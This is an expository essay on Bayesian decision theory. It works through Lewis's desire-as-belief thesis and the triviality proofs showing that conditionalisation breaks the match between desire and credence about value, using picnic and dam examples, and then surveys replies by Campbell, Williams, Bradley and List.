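# Why conditionalisation cannot by itself update value-laden credences, and what else could

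## Credence, desirability and Bayesian learning

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how a rational agent believes, wants and chooses. Its two main ingredients are credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and desirabilities, which measure how good the agent expects things to be if a given proposition is true. The standard Bayesian rule for changing credences in response to evidence is conditionalisation, which most Bayesians regard as a requirement of rationality.

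Some credences are tied to value. For example, someone may want a dam exactly as strongly as she believes it would be good. In 1988 the philosopher David Lewis published a proof that, on certain assumptions, ordinary learning usually makes the strengths of the desire and the belief differ, although it is natural to suppose that they would stay equal in a rational person. Philosophers have argued ever since about which assumption to give up, and about what could replace conditionalisation or work alongside it. Nearly all of this debate relies on a few definitions.

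### Credence and evidence

*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. C(X) is the agent's credence in X. Credences obey the probability axioms: no credence is negative, the credences of all the worlds sum to 1, and a proposition's credence is the sum of the credences of the worlds in it.

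The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* have a convenient example, a picnic that will take place in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park. Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 in Alder, 0.1 in Buckeye and 0.6 in Cedar. She then learns for certain that the picnic will not be in Cedar Park. Under conditionalisation, her new credence in any proposition X is her old credence in X given the evidence E:

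C_new(X) = C(X | E) = C(X and E) / C(E), provided C(E) is above 0.

Her credence in "not Cedar" was 0.4, so her credence in Alder becomes 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and her credence in Buckeye 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. In the procedure described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the agent sets her credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to 0 and multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. Her new credence in a proposition is the sum of her new credences in the possibilities it contains. The common factor is important because it keeps Alder three times as likely as Buckeye, as it was before the news. This seems right, because the news was true in both cases and so gave no reason to favour either.

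In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey shows that conditionalising on a proposition E is right exactly when the agent now fully believes E and her credences conditional on E are the same as before. If both conditions hold, the probability axioms and the definition of conditional probability imply that her new credence in any proposition equals her old credence in it conditional on E. If the experience that made her believe E also changes how much E bears on something else, conditionalisation gives the wrong answer.

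Jeffrey relaxed the demand for certainty. Suppose the agent hears only a muffled voicemail that seems to rule out Cedar Park, and her credence in Cedar falls from 0.6 to 0.2. She has learned no proposition for certain. What has changed is her spread of credence over a partition, a set of mutually exclusive possibilities E1, E2 and so on that between them cover every case. Under Jeffrey conditionalisation she keeps her credences conditional on each cell of the partition and applies the new weights:

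C_new(X) = C(X | E1) × C_new(E1) + C(X | E2) × C_new(E2) + …

Her credence in Alder was 0.75 given "not Cedar" and 0 given "Cedar", so her new credence in Alder is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.6. Her new credence in Buckeye is 0.2. When the credence in one cell of the partition rises to 1, the result is the same as ordinary conditionalisation.

### Desirability

Write V(X) for the desirability of X. Jeffrey's rule for it is an average. Divide X into mutually exclusive ways of being true, X1, X2 and so on. Then

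V(X) = V(X1) × C(X1 | X) + V(X2) × C(X2 | X) + …

Suppose that Alder has desirability 5, Buckeye 3 and Cedar −3. Given that the picnic is in Alder or Buckeye, the agent has credence 0.75 in Alder and 0.25 in Buckeye, so the desirability of "Alder or Buckeye" is 5 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 = 4.5. Adding the two desirabilities would wrongly give 8, which is more than she could get from either park. Weighting them by her unconditional credences would wrongly give 5 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.8, which is less than the worse of the two, merely because both parks were unlikely to begin with.

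The number is often understood as news value, or how much the agent would welcome hearing that X is true. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, note that the statistician Leonard Savage suggested this reading to Jeffrey. News value is different from the strength of the case for doing a particular act. Lewis was a causal decision theorist, so he judged acts by what they would bring about, not by what they are merely evidence for. He still thought Jeffrey's average was the right measure of how desirable a state of affairs is. Hájek and Pettit remark that winning a million dollars is highly desirable whether or not the agent can do anything to make it happen.

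Since the weights are credences, desirability depends on belief. If the agent thought Buckeye three times as likely as Alder, "Alder or Buckeye" would have desirability 3.5 instead of 4.5, although she likes each park as much as before. This dependence disappears only for single worlds. A world can come true in only one way, so there is nothing to average. On the standard picture, as Bradley and List (2009) put it in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, the desire for such a maximally specific proposition is independent of the agent's beliefs. The desirability of an ordinary proposition can therefore change either because the agent's credences change or because the values she puts on the worlds do. Bayesian learning, as usually understood, changes desirability only through credences.

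### How learning changes desirability

Suppose the agent conditionalises on E and leaves the values of the worlds alone. Her weights for X used to be credences given X. They are now credences given both X and E, so

V_E(X) = V(X and E).

After she learns "not Cedar", then, Alder still has desirability 5 and Buckeye still has 3.

Jeffrey, however, usually put the zero of the scale at the tautology, the proposition that is true in every world. To hear that a tautology is true is to hear no news, good or bad. The picnic numbers respected this at the start, because 5 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.6 = 0. They no longer do. With Cedar out of the running, the agent's overall situation, which is what the desirability of the tautology measures, stands at 4.5. If she wants the tautology back at 0 she has to subtract the desirability of what she learned:

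V_E(X) = V(X and E) − V(E).

This re-zeroing gives Alder a desirability of 0.5 and Buckeye −1.5. Buckeye was good news when Cedar was the likely alternative, but it is bad news now that she expects Alder. Re-zeroing subtracts the same amount from every desirability, so Alder is still 2 points better than Buckeye.

If she then learns that the picnic is in Alder Park, the re-zeroed desirability of Alder is 0, however much she likes the place. In general, V_A(A) is 0 on the re-zeroed scale and V(A) on the fixed one.

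Bradley's *Conditional desirability* (1999) proposes a re-zeroed conditional measure, and Wolfgang Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, reports an argument for it. If two independent goods are worth $5 each, so that having both is worth $10, then someone who supposes that she already has one should pay $5 for the other, not $10. The re-zeroed measure gives $5. Schwarz adds that a different test favours the fixed scale. If desirability is how happy the agent would be to find that things stand a certain way, then the desirability of the second good, given the first, is plausibly the desirability of having both.

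He thinks the choice of desirability scale matters no more than the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and he credits the point to Jeffrey (1977), in *A note on the kinematics of preference*. That seems right if we only ask which of two things the agent prefers. The choice is less obviously harmless once someone sets a desirability equal to a credence, because credences have a fixed zero. Whether it undoes Lewis's proof is disputed.

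### Hume, his opponents and Lewis's equation

The decision theory set out above allows any combination of credences and values for the worlds, so nothing in it connects what an agent believes to what she ultimately wants. This is compatible with David Hume's view that there is no such connection. Bradley and List summarise him as holding that beliefs are cognitive attitudes and desires are emotive ones. Hájek and Pettit make the stronger statement that for Hume no belief rationally requires a corresponding desire, or vice versa, even in a perfectly rational person.

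*Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, reprinted from 1988) defends the Humean thesis that "we are moved entirely by desire" and that belief only shows us how to get what we want. Lewis gives a good case for the opposing view. A philosophy department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is an old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is quite the opposite, but clearly a little better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good all things considered. A belief about the good seems to have moved you against your desires.

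Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold. The wish to hire the best candidate is a desire even though it lacks the enthusiasm that comes with the wish to have Neiss down the corridor. This reply preserves the Humean account of what moves people but leaves open whether the cold desire was optional. An anti-Humean can grant that you acted on a desire and still insist that you must have that desire if you believe Meane's appointment would be good.

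To test that idea Lewis turned it into an equation. For any proposition A, let A° (read "A halo") be the proposition that it is good that A. The desire-as-belief thesis is that, for every rational agent,

V(A) = C(A°).

The agent wants A exactly as strongly as she believes that A is good. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (Arló Costa, Collins and Levi, 1995) presents this equation as what it might mean for desire simply to be a belief about what would be good.

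Two features of the equation matter later. First, credences run from 0 to 1 and desirabilities need not, so the thesis makes sense only if there is a best and a worst, and desirabilities are rescaled to the same interval. This generally rules out giving a tautology desirability 0, because its desirability is an average over worlds, and an average of non-negative values is 0 only if every world with any credence has value 0. Second, A° is the same proposition for everybody. As Hájek and Pettit spell out, for each A there is one A° such that the equation holds whatever an agent's credences and desirabilities. So what "good" picks out does not vary between agents, or for one agent as she learns.

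Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's description of the thesis as one anti-Humean position among several, but Bradley and Stefánsson do not. They read it as a claim about what rationality requires, and they quote Michael Smith, a well-known defender of the Humean theory, who allows that rationality may require certain beliefs and desires to go together. They also point out that A° could just as well be the proposition that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires, which many people who reject objective values would be happy to use in the equation. The anti-Humean label is therefore contestable, but it matters little here. If the equation fails under ordinary learning, it fails on either reading of "good", provided the agent can be uncertain about A°.

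### Two ways for a credence to carry value

C(A°) is a credence about value. It obeys the probability axioms, and an agent can conditionalise on evidence that bears on it, just as she can with a credence about rain. It is value-laden because of the principle that ties it to the desirability of A.

Value can also affect the size of a credence. For example, an engineer whose evidence supports a 2 per cent chance that a dam will burst might work with 10 per cent because a burst would be so terrible. Although "the dam will burst" is not a proposition about value, her figure for it reflects how bad a burst would be as well as how likely it is.

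In the engineer's case, we can at least say what the pure figure would have been. Hájek and Pettit point out a deeper version of the problem. In Jeffrey's theory, we derive an agent's credences and desirabilities together from her preferences, but several pairs of credence and desirability functions fit the same preferences, and the credences can differ between pairs. An equation such as V(A) = C(A°) can therefore hold on one representation of an agent and fail on another that fits her preferences just as well.

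### The dam example

Let A be "the dam is built" and A° "it is good that the dam is built". The agent is unsure whether the dam will be funded and whether cheap electricity is worth flooding a valley, and she regards the two questions as unconnected. She gives credence 1/4 to each of the four combinations of truth values for A and A°.

| | A° (it is good that the dam is built) | not-A° |
|---|---|---|
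| A (the dam is built) | credence 1/4, value 1 | credence 1/4, value 0 |
| not-A | credence 1/4 | credence 1/4 |

Goodness is all or nothing here. A world in which the dam exists and its existence is good has value 1, and a world in which the dam exists and its existence is not good has value 0. The bottom row needs no values, because V(A) is an average over worlds where the dam exists. Given A, the agent has credence 1/2 in A° and 1/2 in not-A°, so

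V(A) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

Her credence in A° is the sum of the left-hand column, 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. So V(A) = C(A°), and the desire-as-belief thesis holds for the dam.

If she learns that the dam is built, each cell in the bottom row goes to 0 and each cell in the top row goes to 1/2. Her credence in A° is still 1/2, and V(A) on the fixed scale is also still 1/2, so the two still match. With re-zeroing, V(A) would be 0 and they would not match. The rest of this report therefore uses the fixed scale from 0 to 1, except when discussing re-zeroing itself.

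In the equation, V(A) depends only on how credence divides within the top row of the table, but C(A°) depends on the whole left-hand column, including the cell where nobody builds the dam and it would have been good if they had. Evidence that bears on the bottom row can therefore change the agent's belief that the dam is good without changing her desire for it.

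## The proof that learning breaks the match between belief and desire

In the dam example, one ordinary piece of news is enough to break the match. Suppose an official knows whether the dam will go ahead and whether it would be good. The agent asks him whether at least one of these is true, and he says yes. She trusts him completely, so she learns "A or A°". The yes-or-no question matters because if the official had chosen what to tell her, his choice might have been evidence of something further.

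His answer rules out the cell of the table in which nobody builds the dam and building it would not be good. The other three cells had equal credences and still do, so each goes from 1/4 to 1/3.

| | A° (it is good that the dam is built) | not-A° |
|---|---|---|
| A (the dam is built) | credence 1/3, value 1 | credence 1/3, value 0 |
| not-A | credence 1/3 | credence 0 |

Her credence in A° is now 2/3. Her desire for the dam is still 1/2, because both cells in the top row remain and are still equally likely.

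Each result is reasonable on its own. The news ruled out one way A° could be false and no way it could be true, so she should be more confident of A°. But if the dam goes ahead, the official would have said yes whether it was good or bad, so she learns nothing from his answer about how good a world with the dam would be.

Other news makes desire exceed belief. Suppose she learns instead that the council builds a dam if and only if it would be good. Only "built and good" and "neither built nor good" remain, with credence 1/2 each. Her credence in A° is still 1/2, but V(A) has risen to 1, because any dam the council builds must now be good.

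The mismatch can also arise when the agent doesn't become certain of what she hears. Suppose the official's answer comes over a bad telephone line, and her credence in "A or A°" rises from 3/4 to 0.9. By Jeffrey conditionalisation, the three cells in which "A or A°" is true get 0.3 each, and the last cell gets 0.1. Her credence in A° is now 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, but her desire for the dam is still 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

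### Lewis's first proof

Lewis's 1988 proof generalises the telephone case. As Hájek and Pettit summarise it, a Jeffrey shift changes the credence in A° according to a linear function, but changes the desirability of A according to a quotient of linear functions. The two therefore do not stay equal, except in trivial cases.

To see how this works, let E be any proposition whose credence changes, and let x be its new credence. Jeffrey conditionalisation gives

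C_new(A°) = x × C(A° | E) + (1 − x) × C(A° | not-E).

Plotted against x, this is a straight line. The desirability of A is an average over the A-worlds only, so to calculate it we have to divide by the credence in A, and that credence may also change with x:

V_new(A) = [x × C(A | E) × V(A and E) + (1 − x) × C(A | not-E) × V(A and not-E)] / [x × C(A | E) + (1 − x) × C(A | not-E)].

The numerator and denominator are each linear in x, but their ratio is usually a curve. Setting the line equal to the ratio and multiplying out gives an equation that is at most quadratic in x. Unless the equation holds for every x, it has at most two solutions. One is the agent's original credence in E, where belief and desire matched at the start, so they can match at no more than one other credence in E.

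Suppose, for example, that the agent hears a rumour that the dam is going ahead and is good, and let E be "A and A°". Her credence in E was 1/4. If it becomes x and the other three cells share the rest equally, her credence in A° is (1 + 2x)/3 and her desire for A is 3x/(1 + 2x). Both are 1/2 when x is 1/4, and both are 1 when x is 1. For every x in between, her desire for A is greater than her credence in A°. If the rumour raises her credence in E to 1/2, C(A°) is 2/3 and V(A) is 3/4.

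The two expressions can agree for every x only if E is irrelevant to A, so that the denominator is constant, or irrelevant to A°, so that the line is flat. Even when both conditions hold, agreement is not guaranteed, because the news about the council's policy was irrelevant to A and to A° taken separately, yet it changed V(A).

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, say the proof assumes that Jeffrey conditionalising is a rationally permissible way to change one's mind. Lewis does not need the stronger claim that rational people must always revise their credences this way. The thesis is supposed to be true of every rational agent, so one permissible change that leads from a match to a mismatch refutes it.

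### The thesis implies independence

Lewis later called his first proof "needlessly complicated" and gave a simpler one in *Desire as belief II* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1996). *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams 2010) sets out the simpler proof in small steps. The proof starts with a rational agent for whom the thesis holds, who then learns A itself.

1. Before she learns A, the thesis gives V(A) = C(A°).
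2. On the fixed scale, learning A leaves V(A) where it was, because her credences given A stay the same. This is invariance.
3. By conditionalisation, her new credence in A° is her old credence C(A° | A).
4. She is still rational, so the thesis still holds, and her new credence in A° equals her new desire for A. That desire has not changed, so C(A° | A) = V(A) = C(A°).

It follows that A° is independent of A, so C(A° | A) = C(A°). Hearing that the dam is going ahead must not make the agent any more or less confident that it is good.

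This is already hard to accept. Someone with a modest respect for the planners ought to become a little more confident that the dam is good when she hears that they have decided to build it, but if the thesis is right, she would be irrational to do so. The agent in the dam example satisfied independence at the start only because she regarded the two questions as unconnected.

The second half of the proof shows that she cannot go on satisfying it. Learning "A or A°" rules out no worlds in which the dam exists, so C(A° | A) keeps its old value. But C(A°) rises, so if the two were equal before, they no longer are. Williams notes that this works whenever the agent gives positive credence to all four combinations of A and A°. He adds, fairly, that if the thesis could be saved only for agents who completely rule out one of the four, it would already have failed.

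Hájek and Pettit report that Lewis blames independence for the failure of the desire-as-belief thesis. The thesis is equivalent to a pair of equations, V(A) = C(A° | A) and C(A° | A) = C(A°), and independence is the second. In Hájek and Pettit's example, A is the proposition that a dam is built. If some credence moves from "not built and not good" to "not built but good", C(A°) rises by the amount moved while C(A° | A) stays the same, so the second equation cannot hold both before and after the change. Byrne and Hájek prove a stronger version of Lewis's 1996 result.

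Critics most often dispute the invariance step. Campbell (2017) notes in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that Lewis argued for invariance in detail in 1988, although Bradley and Stefánsson, among others, hold that it is false.

### A shorter proof

Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, found an argument that never requires the agent to end up in the state of having learned A. It starts from the fact that conditionalising on two propositions gives the same result in either order. Let B be any proposition. If the agent learns A and then "A or B", the second step changes nothing, because A already guarantees "A or B". So learning "A or B" and then A leaves her in the same state as learning A alone.

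In Jeffrey's theory, V(A) is the desirability that the agent's overall situation would have if she added A to what she knows. It follows that learning "A or B" leaves V(A) unchanged. Now apply the desire-as-belief thesis twice, once before she learns "A or B" and once after:

C(A° | A or B) = V_{A or B}(A) = V(A) = C(A°).

The subscript marks the desirability she assigns after learning "A or B". So A° has to be independent of "A or B", whatever B is.

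The problem arises when B is A°, because A° must then be independent of "A or A°". A° guarantees "A or A°", so if A° has any credence at all, the credence in "A or A°" given A° is 1. By independence, the unconditional credence in "A or A°" must also be 1, which leaves no credence for the remaining cell, where A and A° are both false.

Russell and Hawthorne call this the Pessimistic Conclusion: "whatever is not good, must be the case." Anyone who thinks the dam might be good has to be certain that if it is not good, the council will build it. Any sensible account of rationality allows people to hope that the council will not build a bad dam.

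The only learning event in this proof is the one the official brought about, so the proof is harder to dismiss as an argument about odd evidence. It still depends on the fixed scale, because resetting the zero point after she learns "A or B" would change V(A).

### Opinionation or indifference

*Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* concludes that only opinionated or indifferent agents can satisfy the desire-as-belief thesis. An opinionated agent is certain, of each proposition, either that it is true or that it is false, and an indifferent agent finds every possibility equally desirable.

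Independence leads to almost the same result in a few lines. If an agent is unsure about both A and A°, independence gives positive credence to all four combinations of the two, and learning "A or A°" then destroys independence. So if independence is to survive learning, an agent who is unsure about A cannot also be unsure about A°. Her credence in A° must be 0 or 1, and by the thesis so must V(A). She must therefore regard every proposition she is unsure about as either perfectly desirable or perfectly worthless.

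Once the agent has three possibilities to consider, this requirement rules out any preference among them. In the picnic example, the options are Alder, Buckeye and Cedar Park, with desirabilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The agent is unsure about each park, so each has desirability 0 or 1. She is also unsure about "Alder or Buckeye", so that has desirability 0 or 1 too. But its desirability is a weighted average of Alder's and Buckeye's, which would lie strictly between 0 and 1 if one were 1 and the other 0. Alder and Buckeye must therefore be equally desirable. By the same reasoning, so must Buckeye and Cedar, which leaves her indifferent among all three parks.

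The argument applies beyond the park example. Anyone with three or more live possibilities must value them all equally. An agent can prefer one outcome to another only if she has narrowed the possibilities down to two, and by then she has made up her mind about nearly everything.

### An objection to the table

Campbell accepts invariance but argues that the proof is unsound for a different reason. He thinks the four-cell table begs the question against the thesis, because it gives A° its own region that overlaps with A.

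Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that it would be good for a good state of affairs to obtain, so a rational agent has credence 1 in H°. For the corresponding reason, she has credence 0 in (not-H)°. The thesis then gives V(H) = 1 and V(not-H) = 0. Since the desirability of her overall situation is the average of these two, weighted by her credences, it comes to C(H). Now let her conditionalise on A. The desirability of her overall situation becomes V(A), and her credence in H becomes C(H | A), so V(A) = C(H | A). With the thesis once more, this gives

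C(A°) = C(H | A).

Campbell infers that C(A°) is implicitly a conditional credence, the agent's credence that things are good given that A is true. If C(A°) is already conditional on A, conditionalising on A again changes nothing, so independence still holds.

The equation does seem to follow from the thesis, but a version of Russell and Hawthorne's argument about conditionals shows that no fixed proposition can satisfy it for long. Suppose that A might be true with H or without it. If the agent learns that H is false, C(H | A) drops to 0, so C(A°) must drop to 0 as well. If she learns that H is true, C(H | A) rises to 1, and so must C(A°). Only propositions she regards as equivalent to H behave this way. She must then treat "it is good that the dam is built" and "it is good that it rains tomorrow" as both equivalent to "a good state of affairs obtains". V(A) therefore equals C(H) for every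 such A, which makes her indifferent between them again.

Campbell foresees a reply of this kind, since Lewis had proved in 1976 that no proposition can have a credence that always equals a given conditional credence. Campbell answers that this would be a different argument from the one Lewis used against desire-as-belief, and that the 1976 results are controversial. It is a different argument, but the thesis fails either way. The controversy does not help the thesis much either, because the version just given uses only two conditionalisations and the assumption that A° stays the same proposition throughout, which are the premises that Lewis's own proof needed.

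### Weaker ties between belief and desire

Hájek and Pettit point out that it would not help to require only that V(A) be nearly equal to C(A°), because the gap can be very large. Suppose the agent thinks the dam has a 1 per cent chance of going ahead and, independently, a 10 per cent chance of being good. Her credence in "A or A°" is then 0.109. If the official tells her that this disjunction is true, her credence in A° rises from 0.1 to about 0.92, but her desire for the dam remains 0.1.

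Desire doesn't stay proportional to belief either, because learning can change the ratio between them. In the original dam example, desire divided by belief started at 1. It fell to 3/4 after the official's answer, and it would have risen to 2 after the news about the council's policy.

Goodness could also come in degrees, so that the desire for A has to match how good the agent expects A to be, instead of how likely she thinks it is to be good. Williams reports that Lewis's 1988 paper also covers this version. A looser tie sets the desire for A equal to the goodness the agent expects conditional on A being true. *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* proves that this tie and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. That result does less damage than Lewis's, because anyone who likes the tie can reject one of the other three conditions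 instead.

Russell and Hawthorne move further from Lewis's equation, which they find odd for reasons unrelated to learning. The equation requires a best and a worst possible outcome, though there may be no limit to how good things can get. It also equates how likely something is to be good with how good it is likely to be, though these can differ. Suppose a box almost certainly holds a pair of socks, which would be mildly good, but has a small chance of holding a deadly python. The agent should be confident that getting the box is good but should not want it.

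So they state principles with no such equation in them, including two that sound like platitudes. The first, Good News, is that if the agent learns that A is good, then A should be good news for her, meaning that the desirability of A should be higher than that of a tautology, which measures her overall situation as it stands, unless she has ruled A out. The second, Comparative Value, is that if she learns that A is better than B, the desirability of A should be higher than that of B, unless she has ruled out one of them.

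Good News still fails. Suppose some rational agent thinks it possible that the dam goes ahead and is good. Let her learn A and then A°. She has not ruled A out, so Good News requires V(A) to be higher than the desirability of her overall situation. But V(A) is the desirability her situation would have if she learned A again, after A and A°. Since order does not matter, this is the same as learning A twice and then A°. Learning something twice is no different from learning it once, so this is the same as learning A and then A°, which she has already done. V(A) therefore equals the desirability of her overall situation, which contradicts Good News.

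It follows that no rational agent who satisfies Good News can think it possible for A to be both true and good. Russell and Hawthorne call this Converse Pessimism, the claim that what is good cannot be true.

Exempting agents who are already certain of A, since nobody expects old news to be welcome, does not fix the problem. Suppose an agent learns that she is in one of two worlds, without learning which. In one, the dam exists and is good. In the other, nobody built it but it would have been good. She is certain of A° and unsure about A, so the repaired principle applies to her. The desirability of A is now the value of the world with the dam, and it has to be higher than the average of the two worlds, so the world with the dam must be the better one. Since the same argument works for any such pair, every world with a good dam would have to be better than every world where a dam would have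 been good but was not built, even if the world with the dam also had a terrible earthquake and the one without it had a cure for malaria.

The argument against Comparative Value is nearly the same. Once an agent has learned both A and B, each is as desirable to her as her overall situation, so neither can be more desirable than the other. Comparative Value therefore implies that A, B and "A is better than B" cannot all be true. Yet a million dollars is better news than a pleasant lunch, as Russell and Hawthorne observe, and someone may get both. They also consider Exact Value, the principle that an agent who learns that A is desirable to a certain degree should desire it to that degree. It implies that someone who knows that one box holds ten dollars and another holds twenty cannot get both boxes.

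### The properties of updating that do the work

The arguments against Good News and Comparative Value use only two facts about how the agent revises her state of mind, which Russell and Hawthorne call commutativity and idempotence. Updating is commutative if learning A and then B leaves the agent in the same state as learning B and then A. It is idempotent if learning A twice leaves her in the same state as learning it once.

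Conditionalisation is commutative and idempotent because it works by eliminating worlds. Eliminating the worlds without a dam and then the worlds in which a dam is not good leaves the same worlds as doing it in the other order, and repeating either step changes nothing. Russell and Hawthorne restate the arguments for abstract states of mind, without relying on numbers or the details of conditionalisation. They assume little more than that updating is commutative and idempotent, so any other rule with these two properties has the same problem with Good News. Russell and Hawthorne conclude that anyone determined to keep such principles unchanged should give up commutativity.

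The order of evidence can matter under Jeffrey conditionalisation, on one natural way of understanding it. Russell and Hawthorne do not regard this as an exception to commutativity, because the commutativity they have in mind concerns updates on propositions, and Jeffrey's rule is for evidence of a different kind.

The restatement also avoids an objection to the earlier proofs. Some philosophers think that sentences like "the dam is good" have no truth conditions and so cannot be joined with ordinary factual sentences in a disjunction like "A or A°". If they are right, this blocks every proof above in which the agent learns "A or A°", including Russell and Hawthorne's short proof. The argument against Good News uses no disjunction, since the agent only has to learn that the dam is going ahead and, separately, that it is good.

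### What follows, and what Lewis gave up

The proofs against desire-as-belief show that three claims are jointly inconsistent for any agent who is unsure in the ordinary way about A and A°. The first is that the thesis holds for every proposition and every rational agent. The second is that a rational agent remains rational after conditionalising on any proposition to which she gave positive credence. The third is that A° is the same proposition before and after she learns. The proofs also use Jeffrey's measure of desirability and the fixed scale, and assume that learning does not change the values of individual worlds.

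Byrne and Hájek suggest measuring desires the way causal decision theorists measure acts. Lewis's argument would then no longer work as he wrote it. Williams replies that a closely related argument still works, at least on some versions of causal decision theory. Supposing twice that A were true is the same as supposing it once, so the thesis still implies a form of independence. The agent's credence in A°, on the supposition that A were true, must equal her plain credence in A°. For an agent who knows the objective chances, this means the chance of A° given A must equal the chance of A°. If "A or A°" then becomes certain, the chance of A° goes up but the chance of A° given A does not. Williams grants that the argument cannot be formulated on one version of causal decision theory, but he thinks that version is objectionable on other grounds.

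Williams himself doubts that an agent may conditionalise on every proposition. Lewis needs to assume that someone could learn any proposition with nothing else changing, which is a stronger claim than saying that conditionalisation is the right response whenever someone learns a proposition. Williams is not convinced that people can learn a plain fact such as A without changing their views about what is good. This worry is serious for the 1996 proof, in which the agent learns A, but less serious for the shorter proof, in which she learns "A or A°". She can learn that by asking a well-informed person a question, and a defender of the thesis would have to explain what else the answer changes in her.

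Lewis kept conditionalisation and dropped the thesis. Campbell, who rejects the proof, is right that this was reasonable given the choice as Lewis saw it. Conditionalisation applies to everything an agent can learn, including facts about rain and picnics that have nothing to do with value, and it would be strange to abandon it to save one proposal about how desires relate to beliefs.

Some philosophers have drawn much larger conclusions. Campbell quotes Graham Oddie, who calls the argument "a massive problem for realism about value", and Ruth Weintraub, who says that it "entails subjectivism about ethics". Neither conclusion follows from the proof alone. A dam may be objectively good, and a rational person may have well-founded credences about whether it is, even if rationality does not require her desire for the dam to match her credence that it is good exactly. Hájek and Pettit also think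 that the proof does not affect some versions of realism.

Unlike Lewis, Williams would keep the link between judging something good and wanting it. He thinks the link is too central to many theories of ethics to give up at the first difficulty, and that the best response is a more sophisticated account of updating.

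## When conditionalisation is enough

Bradley and List argue that an agent who learns only plain facts can keep belief and desire equal by ordinary conditionalisation, and that Lewis's conclusion is therefore too strong. The mismatch in the dam example came from an official's answer to an unusual question, which combined a matter of fact (whether there will be a dam) with a matter of value (whether a dam would be good).

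### Separating facts from values

In their construction, each possible world pairs a factual state, which settles everything except questions of value, with an evaluative state, which settles what is good. Every factual state can occur with every evaluative state. A proposition is purely factual if it narrows down only the factual states, and purely evaluative if it narrows down only the evaluative ones.

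Some theories of ethics imply that pairing facts with values in this way allows too many worlds, because the facts about a dam, for example, determine whether it is good. Bradley and List reply that the pairs represent what the agent cannot rule out. Someone who doesn't know the correct theory of value can know every fact about the dam and still wonder whether it is good, even if only one answer is really possible.

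The agent's credence in a pair is her credence in the factual state multiplied by her credence in the evaluative state. Suppose that she has credence 0.5 that the dam goes ahead (A) and 0.6 that it would be good (A°), where A is purely factual and A° purely evaluative. This gives four cells:

| | A° (it is good that the dam is built) | not-A° |
|---|---|---|
| A (the dam is built) | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, value 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, value 0 |
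| not-A | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |

Her desire for the dam is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, the same as her credence in A°. If she learns that the dam is going ahead, the bottom row goes to zero, the top row becomes 0.6 and 0.4, and her desire for the dam and her credence in A° are both still 0.6. If she learns only that a bank has approved the loan, and this raises her credence in the dam to 0.9, the four cells become 0.54, 0.36, 0.06 and 0.04. Her credence in A° is then 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6, and her desire for the dam is 0.54/0.9 = 0.6.

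She can also change her mind about values. If she comes to accept that cheap electricity matters more than scenery, and this raises her credence in A° to 0.8, the left-hand cells in both rows grow by the same factor, so her desire for the dam also rises to 0.8.

Lewis claimed that the desire-as-belief thesis leads to contradiction except in trivial cases. This agent's case is not trivial in any ordinary sense, since she is unsure whether there will be a dam and whether it would be good. She avoids the contradiction because what she learns is restricted.

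### What the separation costs

After mixed evidence, which bears on facts and values together, the agent's joint credences are no longer the product of her factual and evaluative credences. If the official tells her that "A or A°" is true, this rules out the bottom right-hand cell. Her credence in A° rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, while her desire for the dam stays at 0.6. If he tells her instead that A and A° are not both true, her desire for the dam falls to 0, but her credence in A° falls only to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Bradley and List accept this. Their result covers only what they call admissible learning, which excludes the propositions in Lewis's examples because they have both factual and evaluative implications.

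The other cost is that, as long as the product holds, the agent cannot learn anything about value from any fact. Her credence in A° given any purely factual proposition is just her credence in A°. Suppose a friend whose moral judgement she trusts tells her that flooding the valley would be wrong. That the friend said this is a fact about the friend, so learning it cannot change her credence in A°. Nor can learning that everyone who has lived through such a flood came to think it wrong. The restriction may look harmless when the fact is the loss of a salmon run, because a defender can say that this shows the agent which factual state she is in, not how good that state is. But most of us learn about values partly from what other people judge to be right or wrong, and an agent who could not would be worse off.

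Propositions that can come true in several ways raise another difficulty. In the picnic example, the agent has credence 0.3 in Alder Park and 0.1 in Buckeye Park. Suppose she has credence 0.8 that a picnic in Alder would be good and 0.4 that one in Buckeye would be. The desirability of "Alder or Buckeye" is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. If a weather forecast makes the two parks equally likely, it falls to 0.6. But the forecast is purely factual, so it cannot change her credence in any purely evaluative proposition. If the proposition that it would be good to be in one of these two parks is purely evaluative, her credence in it cannot fall with the desirability.

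Bradley and List allow for this in a footnote. They consider the least objectionable version of the thesis to be one that applies only to maximally specific factual propositions, which settle every factual question. The dam example has two factual states, so "the dam is built" counts as maximally specific there. A real dam could be built in countless ways, so the proposition would not be maximally specific, and the restricted thesis does not determine how strongly to desire it.

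### The parallel with chance

A principle can be sound even if it holds only for some kinds of evidence. Lewis defended one such principle, the Principal Principle, which connects credence with objective chance. As Briggs (2008) states it in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, an agent's credence in a proposition should equal the chance she expects it to have, provided she has no inadmissible information. Inadmissible information is, roughly, evidence that bears on the outcome other than by bearing on its chance. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair should have credence 1/2 that it landed heads, unless she has seen how it landed.

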